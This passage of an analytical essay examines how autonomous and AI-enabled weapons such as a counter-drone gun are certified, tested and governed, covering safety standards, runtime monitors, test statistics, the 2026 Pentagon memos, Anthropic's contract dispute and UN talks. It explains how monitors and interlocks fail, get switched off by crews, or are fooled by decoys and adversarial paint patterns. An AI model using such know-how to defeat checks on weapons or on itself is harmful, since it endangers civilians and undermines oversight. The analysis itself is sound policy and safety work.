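Engineers can't rate software on the probability scale because a new program has no failure history, so they can't estimate its reliability the way they can for a metal part. Under the standard, analysts instead assess how much control the software has over the hazard and whether anything independent could intervene. In category 1, the software acts and nothing can reliably intervene in time. In category 2, independent safeguards have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what a display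 shows. In category 3, a separate person or device must complete the software's command, and each hazard has redundant, independent protections. Category 4 software only informs decisions, and category 5 software has no effect on safety.

Analysts combine the category with the severity to get an index from 1 to 5, which sets how much work the developers must do. Every error in the table could kill people, so each has catastrophic severity.

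| Decision | What the gun's software does | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Points the barrel, within fixed barriers | 2 | 1 |
| Fire, automatic mode | Opens fire, sometimes too fast for anyone to react | 1 | 1 |
| Fire, consent mode | Asks for approval and waits | 3 at best | 2 at best |
| Arm | Nothing, because the fuze senses the launch for itself | 5 | 5 |
| Detonate | Sets a burst time that nobody can correct in flight | 1 | 1 |

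Index 1 requires developers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 5 requires no safety work on the gun's software. (The fuze still has its own standard to meet.)

Consent mode belongs in category 3 only if the operator has an independent way to check the target. If the screen shows only the software's own label, the operator is relying on the software to check the software. Consent mode then drops to category 2, and the index returns to 1. The category for automatic mode also depends on the target. The crew has time to intervene against a slow drone that the radar detects 15 km away, but not against one that appears from behind a building. Cautious analysts would grade the software for the case with less warning.

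The index measures how much work is required, not how safe the result is. If developers skip the work required at index 1, the standard doesn't forbid the weapon, but they must record the software's contribution as a High risk. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask someone to accept the risk.

Even the full work may reveal little about the image recogniser. Its code is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds. Its recognition depends on millions of numbers set during training, which a reviewer can't read as instructions. The standard counts data as software, so it covers those numbers, but reviewing the code does not explain them. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a webinar from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC about safety certification at the US Army's aviation and missile command,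 makes a similar point. According to its summary, the overall process can cope with new technology, but the techniques and criteria need adapting. The current edition of the standard, which a catalogue lists as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is three years old.

### Protections around the learned software

Since nobody can fully verify the recogniser, engineers surround it with simpler parts that they can verify.

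The simplest are limits on area and time. For the gun, these would be a permitted arc, a maximum range and an expiry time for automatic mode, perhaps ten minutes. For a munition that searches, they would be a search area and a deadline. Limits on area work only while the weapon knows where it is. If false satellite signals shift its estimated position by 1 km, a munition confined to a square 2 km wide will search a square that lies half outside the permitted one. A deadline is harder to defeat because it needs only a clock, and it also limits how far the weapon can go:

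farthest distance, ignoring wind = speed × time = 30 m/s × 1,200 s = 36 km

That limit is loose, but it still applies when navigation fails. Neither kind of limit prevents mistakes within it, such as firing at a helicopter that crosses the permitted arc in the ninth minute.

A weapon that reaches a limit has to end the attack, which isn't instantaneous. Suppose the gun fires 10 shells a second and each flies for 2 seconds:

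shells in the air = 10 per second × 2 s = 20

An order to stop cannot recall those 20 shells, so designers have to set the limit some way inside the actual boundary. The weapon also has to stop by default. The Department of Defense's directive allows it to request further input instead, but nobody will answer that request under jamming.

An interlock outside the learned software can block fire towards the village regardless of the recogniser's output. It doesn't need to interpret images, and engineers can check it at every angle of the barrel. But it cannot protect a helicopter in an arc where firing is allowed, and blocking a wide arc gives an enemy a safe approach. Crews and technicians can also leave an interlock off, as somebody apparently did with the end-stops at Lohatla.

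Engineers can also add a runtime monitor, a small program or device that checks the recogniser's output against fixed rules while the gun operates. When the recogniser reports a small drone, the monitor could compare that label with the object's size on radar and block the gun from firing if the object is as large as a helicopter. A rule about speed would be less useful, because a helicopter and a long-range drone can both fly at 50 metres a second. The monitor should be able to block firing but never start it, so that a fault in the monitor can't cause a wrong attack.

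A monitor catches only errors that break its rules. It would let the gun shoot down a journalist's drone that has the same size and speed as an enemy one. If the monitor and the recogniser rely on the same faulty radar track, they may fail together. Strict rules will also stop the gun from firing at some attacking drones, and a crew that loses a fuel depot this way will want to switch the monitor off.

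The directive requires anti-tamper measures, which make it harder for unauthorised people to alter the software or the list of targets. These measures don't protect against a decoy, which needs no access to the gun, or an authorised officer who enters the wrong sector. They can also hinder investigators. Ukrainian investigators could examine the code of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia because its computer was unencrypted.

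Records of each decision help people correct the weapon afterwards. The record should include the sensor data, the label the software gave the target, what the operator's screen showed, and every change of mode with the name of the person who made it. The *Vincennes* recordings, for example, contradicted the crew's reports that the aircraft was descending. With machine-learning software, the record will show which label the software gave but seldom why. A munition that destroys itself has to send its record by radio before impact, and jamming may prevent this.

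Under MIL-STD-882E, analysts use accident reports and user feedback to update the hazard analysis. If these show a hazard is more likely than the analysts thought, an official must accept the revised risk.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers fly a helicopter past the gun 300 times and the software labels it correctly every time. The true error rate could still be about 1 in 100. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

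(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300. Testers would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 in 10,000. At one pass every ten minutes, day and night, 30,000 passes would take 208 days.

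An error rate of one in 10,000 isn't very low for a weapon in constant use. If 100 such guns each assessed 50 harmless objects a day, together they would mislabel one every two days on average.

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand passes by one helicopter in clear desert air mostly repeat the same observation. The Pentagon's tests of self-destructing mines show that a good record can mislead. Almost 67,000 proving-ground trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 22,000, or about five failures among all the mines that American forces reported using in the Gulf War. The clearance contractor reported hundreds of times that many in one sector of Kuwait, though its count is disputed. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so the proving ground evidently did not reproduce conditions in Kuwait.

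Testers might run 30,000 simulated passes in one night. These passes are good at exposing programming errors, but the resulting failure rate applies only to simulated helicopters. If the simulation leaves out the glare of a low sun, it provides no evidence about how the gun handles glare. Testers can also seek out the hardest cases, which finds faults faster than random passes do. However, the gun will meet hard cases less often in service, so the share it gets wrong in these tests isn't its failure rate in service.

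Dividing the gun into independent parts reduces the number of trials needed. If 300 clean trials show that the recogniser fails less than once in 100 times, and another 300 show the same for a monitor with its own sensor, both should fail at once less than about once in 10,000 times. That takes 600 trials instead of the 30,000 needed to test the two together. But the calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, and 600 trials would probably not reveal a shared cause that makes both fail once in 5,000 times.

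### Updates and enemies

Test results apply to the software version that testers tried. A retrained recogniser may have the same overall accuracy as the old one but fail on different helicopters. The nightly retraining in the Pentagon's 2025 drone memo would leave testers a few hours to repeat work that took 208 days.

Testers can automate some of the testing by replaying stored recordings. The Department of Defense's directive requires tests after software changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, with automated tools whenever feasible. But developers who see their score on the same recordings every night will gradually fit the software to them. Testers should keep some recordings hidden and keep adding new ones from the field.

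An update that lets the weapon do something new needs more testing. The directive requires tailored tests of each new or revised "operating state", meaning the weapon's status at a given moment. If an update changes which states can follow which, the whole weapon may have to repeat its operational tests. In the F/A-18 shootdown, bringing the launchers to readiness led to a launch, although the same step was harmless in another mode. An update could create a similar combination even if each part still passed its own test.

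Slow retesting also creates risk. If developers find that the recogniser mislabels ambulance helicopters, the faulty version stays in service while they test the fix, unless commanders switch the guns off. The directive requires evidence, before most autonomous weapons enter service, that developers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct such behaviour. The best way to allow both retesting and quick correction is to keep the barriers, the monitor and the fuze unchanged while the recogniser changes. Evidence about those parts then remains valid, and those parts also limit the harm a bad update can do.

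Failure rates from testing also mean much less when an enemy can choose the conditions. Suppose one paint pattern in 10,000 makes the recogniser mistake a drone for a bird. Testers who try patterns at random will probably miss it, but an enemy who discovers it will paint every drone that way, and the recogniser will fail almost every time. An enemy could also fly a drone close to a helicopter to draw fire towards the helicopter.

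The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" and lists jamming, false signals and decoys as causes of failure, alongside coding errors. A separate Department of Defense manual (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers who play the enemy can find some tricks in advance, but they can't show that none remain.

### Scharre and Hall on what makes a failure dangerous

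Scharre argues that complex systems will eventually fail in ways that testers did not foresee. He measures the danger by damage potential, which depends on how dangerous the task and surroundings are and how long a failure goes uncorrected.

Suppose a faulty update makes the gun attack two wrong objects a minute in automatic mode, and the crew takes three minutes to understand the problem and switch it off:

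wrong attacks = 2 per minute × 3 minutes = 6

If 100 bases installed the same update and their crews were equally slow, the total would be 600. Scharre uses the term "mass fratricide" for the worst version of this, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. Human crews also make mistakes, but rarely all the same one at the same time. In consent mode, a crew that noticed the first wrong target could prevent the rest.

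This corrects a gap in the severity scale, which stops at one death. Scharre's claim that failure is inevitable over a long enough period is less useful, because it is true of any system with a failure rate above zero, including a human crew. The rate and size of the failures matter more. His argument is stronger for learned software, because testers can't show that its failure rate is very low. It is weakest where it assumes that a person in the loop provides a natural fail-safe. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado needed its crew's order to fire, and the crew gave it. Scharre also accepts that people can manage the risks of very simple autonomous weapons in limited, controlled settings. Such weapons might include a gun that fires only at small objects near a fence.

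Hall, a retired US Air Force colonel who analysed autonomy programmes for the Joint Staff, draws on weapons-safety practice in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) to offer an answer to Scharre, though he never mentions him. Hall accepts that risk grows with complexity and that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts. But he thinks the existing reviews can manage this with minor changes.

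Under the process he describes, any munition that an American service could use in a joint operation needs a joint weapons safety review. The organisation that wants the weapon first weighs its risks against its benefits. Reviewers then examine how people will store, handle, transport and use it. The first round of review should finish before full engineering development begins, and reviews continue through the weapon's life. Safety requirements become measurable thresholds, and a weapon that misses one may lose its approved status or go back for changes. A separate Department of Defense guide helps designers of unmanned systems prepare for each service's own safety reviews.

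Such a review has an advantage over Scharre's warning because it lets named people stop a weapon before thousands are built. But Hall's thresholds do not measure the failure that most worries Scharre. Hall would make three kinds of requirement mandatory: protecting friendly personnel, system survival, and connection to military data networks. His sample measures include reporting a tracked person's location within two minutes and keeping data delays under five seconds. None of them limits how often the weapon may attack the wrong target, or how many times it may do so before somebody stops it.

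Reviewers could add such a limit without changing the process much. They might require that a crew be able to stop the gun after one wrong attack, and that no update reach every base on the same day. Scharre's measure would then become one of Hall's thresholds. Scharre and Hall would still disagree about whether reviewers can trust the test evidence, and for learned recognition the arithmetic supports Scharre's view.

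### The 2026 memos on counter-drone weapons and software

A Pentagon memo dated 28 September 2026 would apply to the imagined gun if it stood on an American base. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a republished official announcement, the armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same counter-drone system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should give interim or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. They must explain each denial in writing to a joint task force. If they don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office.

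The memo therefore changes when reviews happen and how much pressure reviewers face, though the announcement describes no change to the method of analysis. Ending duplicate reviews is reasonable, because a second board reviewing the same evidence will rarely find anything new. Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult. A gun with a retrained recogniser has the same barrel, radar and name, but its old test results may no longer apply. Moving a gun from a desert base to one beside a town changes who could be hurt, even if the paperwork describes the same use.

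Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will also keep a shared store of hazard assessments for these reviews. Sharing will spread mistakes as quickly as good analysis. If one team overlooks the helicopters, every base that reuses its assessment may overlook them too.

On 5 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, in which he tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Leaving a base undefended is a risk that belongs in the analysis, but so is approving an unsafe gun, and in these accounts only delays and denials go to the task force. The reported corrections route legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser and do not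 change the safety provisions.

The other document is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It covers nearly all the department's software, including software built into weapons, and tells developers to test continuously instead of treating testing as a final step. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers remain accountable for code that AI writes and must verify an AI system's performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards.

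The instruction doesn't cancel weapon safety reviews, but its long list of references omits MIL-STD-882E, the instruction on joint weapon safety reviews, the directive on autonomy, and the 2024 manual on testing autonomous systems. A team that followed only this instruction could release updates every week without learning that a safety board expected to see them. The instruction also doesn't specify whether retraining a recogniser counts as an AI-generated change. If it doesn't, a person would have to approve a new line of AI-written code in the gun's firing logic, but might not have to approve a retrained recogniser with several million new learned numbers, even though it could change what the gun shoots at.

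## Laws and policies on what must stay with people

No law that binds every armed force requires a person to aim, fire, arm or detonate a weapon. The Mine Ban Treaty comes closest, because its members may use a Claymore only if a soldier sets it off. Other rules govern people's earlier choices of what to attack and which weapon to use. These rules mostly allow equipment to handle aiming, arming and detonation, but they differ on whether it may also decide to fire.

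### The law of armed conflict

Under the duty of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. The duties of proportionality and precaution already limit their choice of fuze mode. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, so the law binds the officer who launches a weapon rather than its guidance computer.

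The law therefore lets software make all four decisions, provided that somebody could judge the likely result beforehand. That judgment is harder when the order covers a larger area and a longer time. An officer who sends a drone to hit any tank in a small wood within five minutes can know roughly what else is in the wood. If the order covers a town for six hours, the officer has to judge attacks on vehicles that haven't arrived yet, in streets where people will keep coming and going.

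Proportionality is the hardest duty to settle in advance. Software might count the people near a bridge, but the military value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan. Destroying it may bring a large advantage before an enemy column crosses and almost none an hour later. An attack by a weapon that chooses when to fire could therefore be lawful at noon but unlawful at one o'clock, even if the weapon's camera shows the same scene.

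ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". Users who don't know this can't make the judgements the law requires of them. How much users know depends on the weapon. A Harpy crew knows that the weapon will dive on a radar, though not which one or when, while a crew that launches a drone against "vehicles" knows much less.

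The protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This rule is the closest the law comes to requiring a veto. It can't require every munition to be recallable, since an artillery shell can't be called back. It is less clear whether an armed force may build a drone that flies for 20 minutes with no way to stop it, and then argue that stopping it was not feasible.

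Members of the protocol must also review each new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but Pentagon policy requires a similar legal review. These reviews are the law's only check on a weapon's design before anyone uses it, but they are weak because the protocol sets no procedure, each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results. A reviewer can readily assess a fuze that always follows the same rule, but whether target-recognition software is lawful depends on its error rates in places the reviewer has to anticipate, and testers may not know those rates.

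### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The Pentagon's directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". American officials defend this flexibility by arguing that the right level differs between a ship's gun and a long-range missile, and that judgement over the use of force is not the same as manual control of the weapon. Both points are fair, but reviewers have little reason to reject any weapon under a standard that fits them all.

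The phrase covers the decision to attack and does not assign the later decisions on aiming, firing, arming and detonation to a person. The senior review gives it practical force. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before troops receive it. The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review.

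| Weapon and use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attack, and targets only equipment | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and targets only equipment | Exempt |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment | Exempt |
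| Any other autonomous weapon | Required before development and again before fielding |

The exemptions for defensive weapons rest on the sensible idea that shooting at objects close to the people under attack carries less risk than hunting for targets far away. "Equipment" is a loose limit, though, because an aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a crew inside. An air defence battery in automatic mode could therefore qualify. In 2003, two Patriot batteries, which also have an automatic mode, shot down friendly aircraft and killed their crews.

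The first exemption is the widest. A missile that automates aiming, firing, arming and detonation needs no senior review if an operator picked the target. Because the requirement depends on who selects the target, a developer can avoid the review by adding one human approval step to an otherwise automatic weapon. Such a weapon must still pass legal review, safety review and testing. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

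Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are, because the public record doesn't show what share of weapons they have approved. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company with a Pentagon contract, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive does. Its model, Claude, was running on classified networks. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

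The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasons on 26 February. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary for defence. But he argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no person involved. This objection is about engineering, so it could in principle be resolved by better test results.

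The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. This position is strong because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a company how it interprets its terms of service. Its weakness is that requiring operations to be lawful limits automation very little, since the law allows software to decide aiming, firing, arming and detonation if people can foresee the result.

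On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Under the terms OpenAI published, its AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause may rule out very little, because the directive does not forbid autonomous weapons and does not specify how much human judgement it requires. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not loosen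 the contract.

Neither company's terms deal with arming or detonation, and there is little reason for them to. A general-purpose model is a poor choice for steering a drone in its last seconds of flight, and the fuze standard makes it almost impossible to use one to arm a warhead. Such a model is much better suited to sorting reports and proposing targets, the tasks for which the directive's definitions are weakest.

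### The June memorandum and Senator Gallego's letter

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). DefenseScoop reports that it ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but three months later no new text was public, so the 2023 version remains the only published policy.

There is a good case for updating the directive regularly. It dates from January 2023, before cheap drones with image recognition became common at the front, and its definitions fit them badly. The order worried people because the memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for adapting commercial and open-source AI.

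Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) asks how the new directive will prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians, and whether the department has told allies about autonomous weapons based in or passing through their territory. He also asks whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office responsible for such weapons, has any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He asks for answers by 26 June.

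His most original argument is that an enemy might want an American weapon to kill civilians by accident. If this happened in a country that hosts American forces, its government might close bases or refuse overflights, so the enemy would gain more from tricking the weapon than from destroying it. A decoy costing a few hundred dollars could draw fire onto a market, and the government might close an airfield in response.

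Gallego slightly overstates what the existing directive does when he writes of procedures that "ensure" weapons work as intended. The directive requires evidence that they do, and for machine-learning software that evidence is limited. But his questions also cover software that only recommends targets, which is not subject to the directive's senior review.

The organisation that would use these weapons is moving faster than the published policy. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

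### The Senate committee's text

Congress could write some of these rules into law, so that a defence secretary could not change them. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would codify the directive's review process and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also sets out what weapons must provide. The table lists each requirement with the main difficulty in meeting it.

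| Requirement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the system | Supervision doesn't help when a missile arrives before anyone can react |
| Operators can intervene or end an engagement | Nobody can recall shells in flight, and jamming can block an abort signal |
| Fail-safes allow manual control | This suits a gun or a vehicle, but a munition in its final dive may have no link to a pilot |
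| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | The most reliable radio links may carry only still pictures |
| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | Learned software can record the label it gave a target but seldom the reason |

A strict reading of the list would prohibit some weapons that the United States has owned. The CAPTOR mine could not have complied, because nobody was watching when it released its torpedo. A fire-and-forget missile might also fail if the rules fully covered semi-autonomous weapons. But officials would probably interpret "allow for supervision" as they have interpreted "appropriate", and let the meaning vary with the weapon.

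The requirements concern target selection and firing. With one exception, they do not make a person responsible for arming or for the moment of detonation. The exception is the draft's ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A warhead's fuze has to control the instant of the explosion because no person could, so the clause only makes sense as a rule about the decision to use the weapon. The clause does not cover aim. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out, so software could still help choose where the warheads go.

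The incident repository may be the most useful part. It would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are far more common than deaths. Suppose that a base's gun wrongly tracks a friendly helicopter 50 times for each time it fires at one. A repository could let engineers find the fault from the first few reports, when they might otherwise learn of it from a crash. But crews will report near misses only if they don't expect to be punished for them, and a statute can't guarantee that.

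The draft's testing requirement looks the least secure. It requires the Pentagon's operational test office to show that these weapons work against enemies who adapt, but in the same year the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. If there were more weapons and fewer testers, each weapon would get less scrutiny, whatever the statute required.

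Republicans on the committee accepted this language into the base text, although much of it came from a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. That suggests broader support than a party-line amendment would have. The June text is still one committee's draft and is not binding, and provisions of this sort often change or disappear when negotiators from the two houses merge their bills.

### The UN talks after November 2026

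Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the mine rules in Amended Protocol II. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on the elements of a possible agreement, and it adopted a report on 4 September 2026.

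The GGE on LAWS had to define which weapons it was discussing. Its *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Before the group adopted its report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the final wording should be read as referring to what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A drone that can run a whole attack alone would therefore seem to fall under the description even when an operator approves every strike. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by promising to follow a procedure such as operator approval.

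The July draft of the report contained rules as well as definitions. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft's prohibition on using such weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The draft also called for human judgement and control, tests in realistic and variable surroundings, and adequately predictable and reliable performance in identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The rule about effects applies to aiming, firing, arming and detonation, so using a weapon that aims perfectly could still break it if nobody could predict where the warhead might burst.

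The ICRC thought two rules were missing. One would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC sees a significant risk that such weapons would unlawfully attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces or criminals might use them.

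The other rule would limit targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, but a bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and they may have got off by the time a weapon arrives. This rule would have forbidden sending an autonomous drone against the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, however the attackers thought the other side was using it. It would also stop armies from using autonomous weapons against the civilian vans in which many soldiers now travel. That military disadvantage is probably one reason why the restriction, which earlier drafts contained, was removed.

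More changes came in the last two days. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records the chair removing a paragraph because some delegations thought that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. He also changed a provision on understanding the weapon. Since it is difficult to ensure that people do understand a system, the new version asked states to ensure only that it can be understood. A weapon that an engineer could explain after a month's study would satisfy the new wording, even if the operator who has to approve its next shot has no idea how it works.

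Governments also accepted the report while interpreting it differently. Türkiye told the chair that nothing in it should require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that its references to human judgement create no new legal standard. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia says human control is important but each state should choose its form. Austria complains that a few delegations forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and says another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing.

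The review conference ended on 21 November without such a mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes it to Russia. Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked the mandate alone. The members instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

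The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the outcome. Both reactions are reasonable. The group now has to write an actual text for the first time, but governments may easily accept strict wording while it could still become voluntary, then fight over every line if someone proposes making it binding. According to JURIST, campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. That is still not enough under this convention, even though it is about three-quarters of the membership if all 98 belong to it.

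### British policy

In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. For some systems, the ministry says, a person may exercise control by setting the limits within which the weapon operates, so the involvement need not come at the moment of attack.

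This allows software to fire if people set suitable limits beforehand. British warships carry the Phalanx, which can pick a target and open fire by itself, so Britain's claim to have no fully autonomous weapons depends on a narrow meaning of "fully". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition. The government declined, partly because it feared that a fixed definition would help opponents and quickly become outdated. Without a definition, nobody outside the ministry can check whether a new weapon is fully autonomous. The policy is stricter about nuclear weapons, which must remain under "human political control" at all times.

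Britain has long argued that existing law is enough. In September 2026 its delegates warmly welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but they did not join Austria in calling for treaty negotiations. In practice the British position is close to the American one, since both countries reject a single required level of control and rely on national reviews to find the right level for each weapon.

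### Would a treaty help?

Human Rights Watch has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2012. It argues first that there may be no one to hold responsible if such a weapon kills a family by mistake. The commander can say that the software chose the target, the programmer can say that the commander chose where to use the weapon, and the manufacturer can say that the weapon passed its tests. All three may be telling the truth, and a court may find that none of them had the knowledge or intent that a crime requires. The organisation also argues that a machine cannot weigh the value of a human life, and that killing people by matching sensor data to a profile denies their dignity even when the match is correct.

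A treaty banning a type of weapon would also apply before the weapon is built in large numbers, whereas courts applying existing law judge attacks one at a time, often years later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the September report is a sufficient basis for starting negotiations, though it leaves out some of the progress made in the talks.

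The usual objection to a treaty is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would not join. Campaigners reply that the Mine Ban Treaty influenced countries that never joined. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after the Gulf War, although it was free to. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, though Russia calls that counterproductive. Several states that gave up mines when they felt safe withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty when they no longer did, which suggests that such treaties have limits. A rule against autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start, because the countries now fighting consider the weapons useful.

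The treaty's terms matter as much as which states join it. A ban on weapons that target people would be fairly clear, and most existing air defences could comply. If the treaty instead set a general requirement of "meaningful human control", governments would disagree about what "meaningful" means, as they already do about "appropriate".

### Control through design and tasking

Brennan Deveraux, a US Army strategist, argues that autonomy doesn't remove people from the decision, because they control these weapons by designing them and giving them their tasks. An artillery crew can't call back a shell, yet nobody says the shell decided to land. Engineers decide what an autonomous weapon can recognise and what it will do in response, and a commander decides where and when it goes, and against what. On this view, asking for a person at the moment of firing wrongly treats one form of control as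 the only form.

Fuzes support his argument. Designers have controlled arming and detonation in advance for a century, and nobody wants a soldier to arm each shell in flight. This works because the conditions a fuze responds to stay the same. A gun produces nearly the same acceleration on every shot, in peace or war, so an engineer can write a reliable rule for it years ahead.

The choice of target depends on facts that change. A designer can't know who will be in a particular street on the day of a strike, and a commander's knowledge of it starts to go out of date once the weapon is launched. Deveraux's claim is therefore most convincing when little time passes between the tasking and the strike, or when the target can hardly be mistaken for anything civilian. If control lies in the design, the designers also need to test the weapon thoroughly and answer for the result, but current policy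 puts them under pressure to hurry.

### Software that hands out targets

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposes to treat software that assigns targets to groups of drones as a weapon system in its own right, because target selection no longer has to happen inside the weapon. Suppose a program in a command post collects pictures from 50 drones, finds 50 vehicles and assigns one to each drone. An officer approves the plan with a single click. Each drone then attacks a target that an operator has approved, so each can count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review. The program that chose the targets contains no explosive, and a reviewer who inspects only the drones will not examine it.

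The single click is doing a great deal of work in that example. If the officer spent 25 seconds on each vehicle, as in the time budget for a ship's gun, checking the plan would take:

50 × 25 s = 1,250 s ≈ 21 minutes

Few officers would wait that long while the vehicles moved. Under the CSIS proposal, the program would need its own tests and approvals. Reviewers could ask how often it mislabels a vehicle and how many of its mistakes officers catch.

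Programs that sort satellite photographs, and even maps, also influence who gets attacked, but if all of these counted as weapons, reviewers would have no time left for the dangerous ones. A workable test might be to count a program as a weapon if its target list can reach the weapons before a person has examined each target separately. The 50-drone program would then count as a weapon, and so would Lavender if the +972 report about it is right. A photograph sorter whose results go to an analyst for days of study would not.

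### How long a group remains a group

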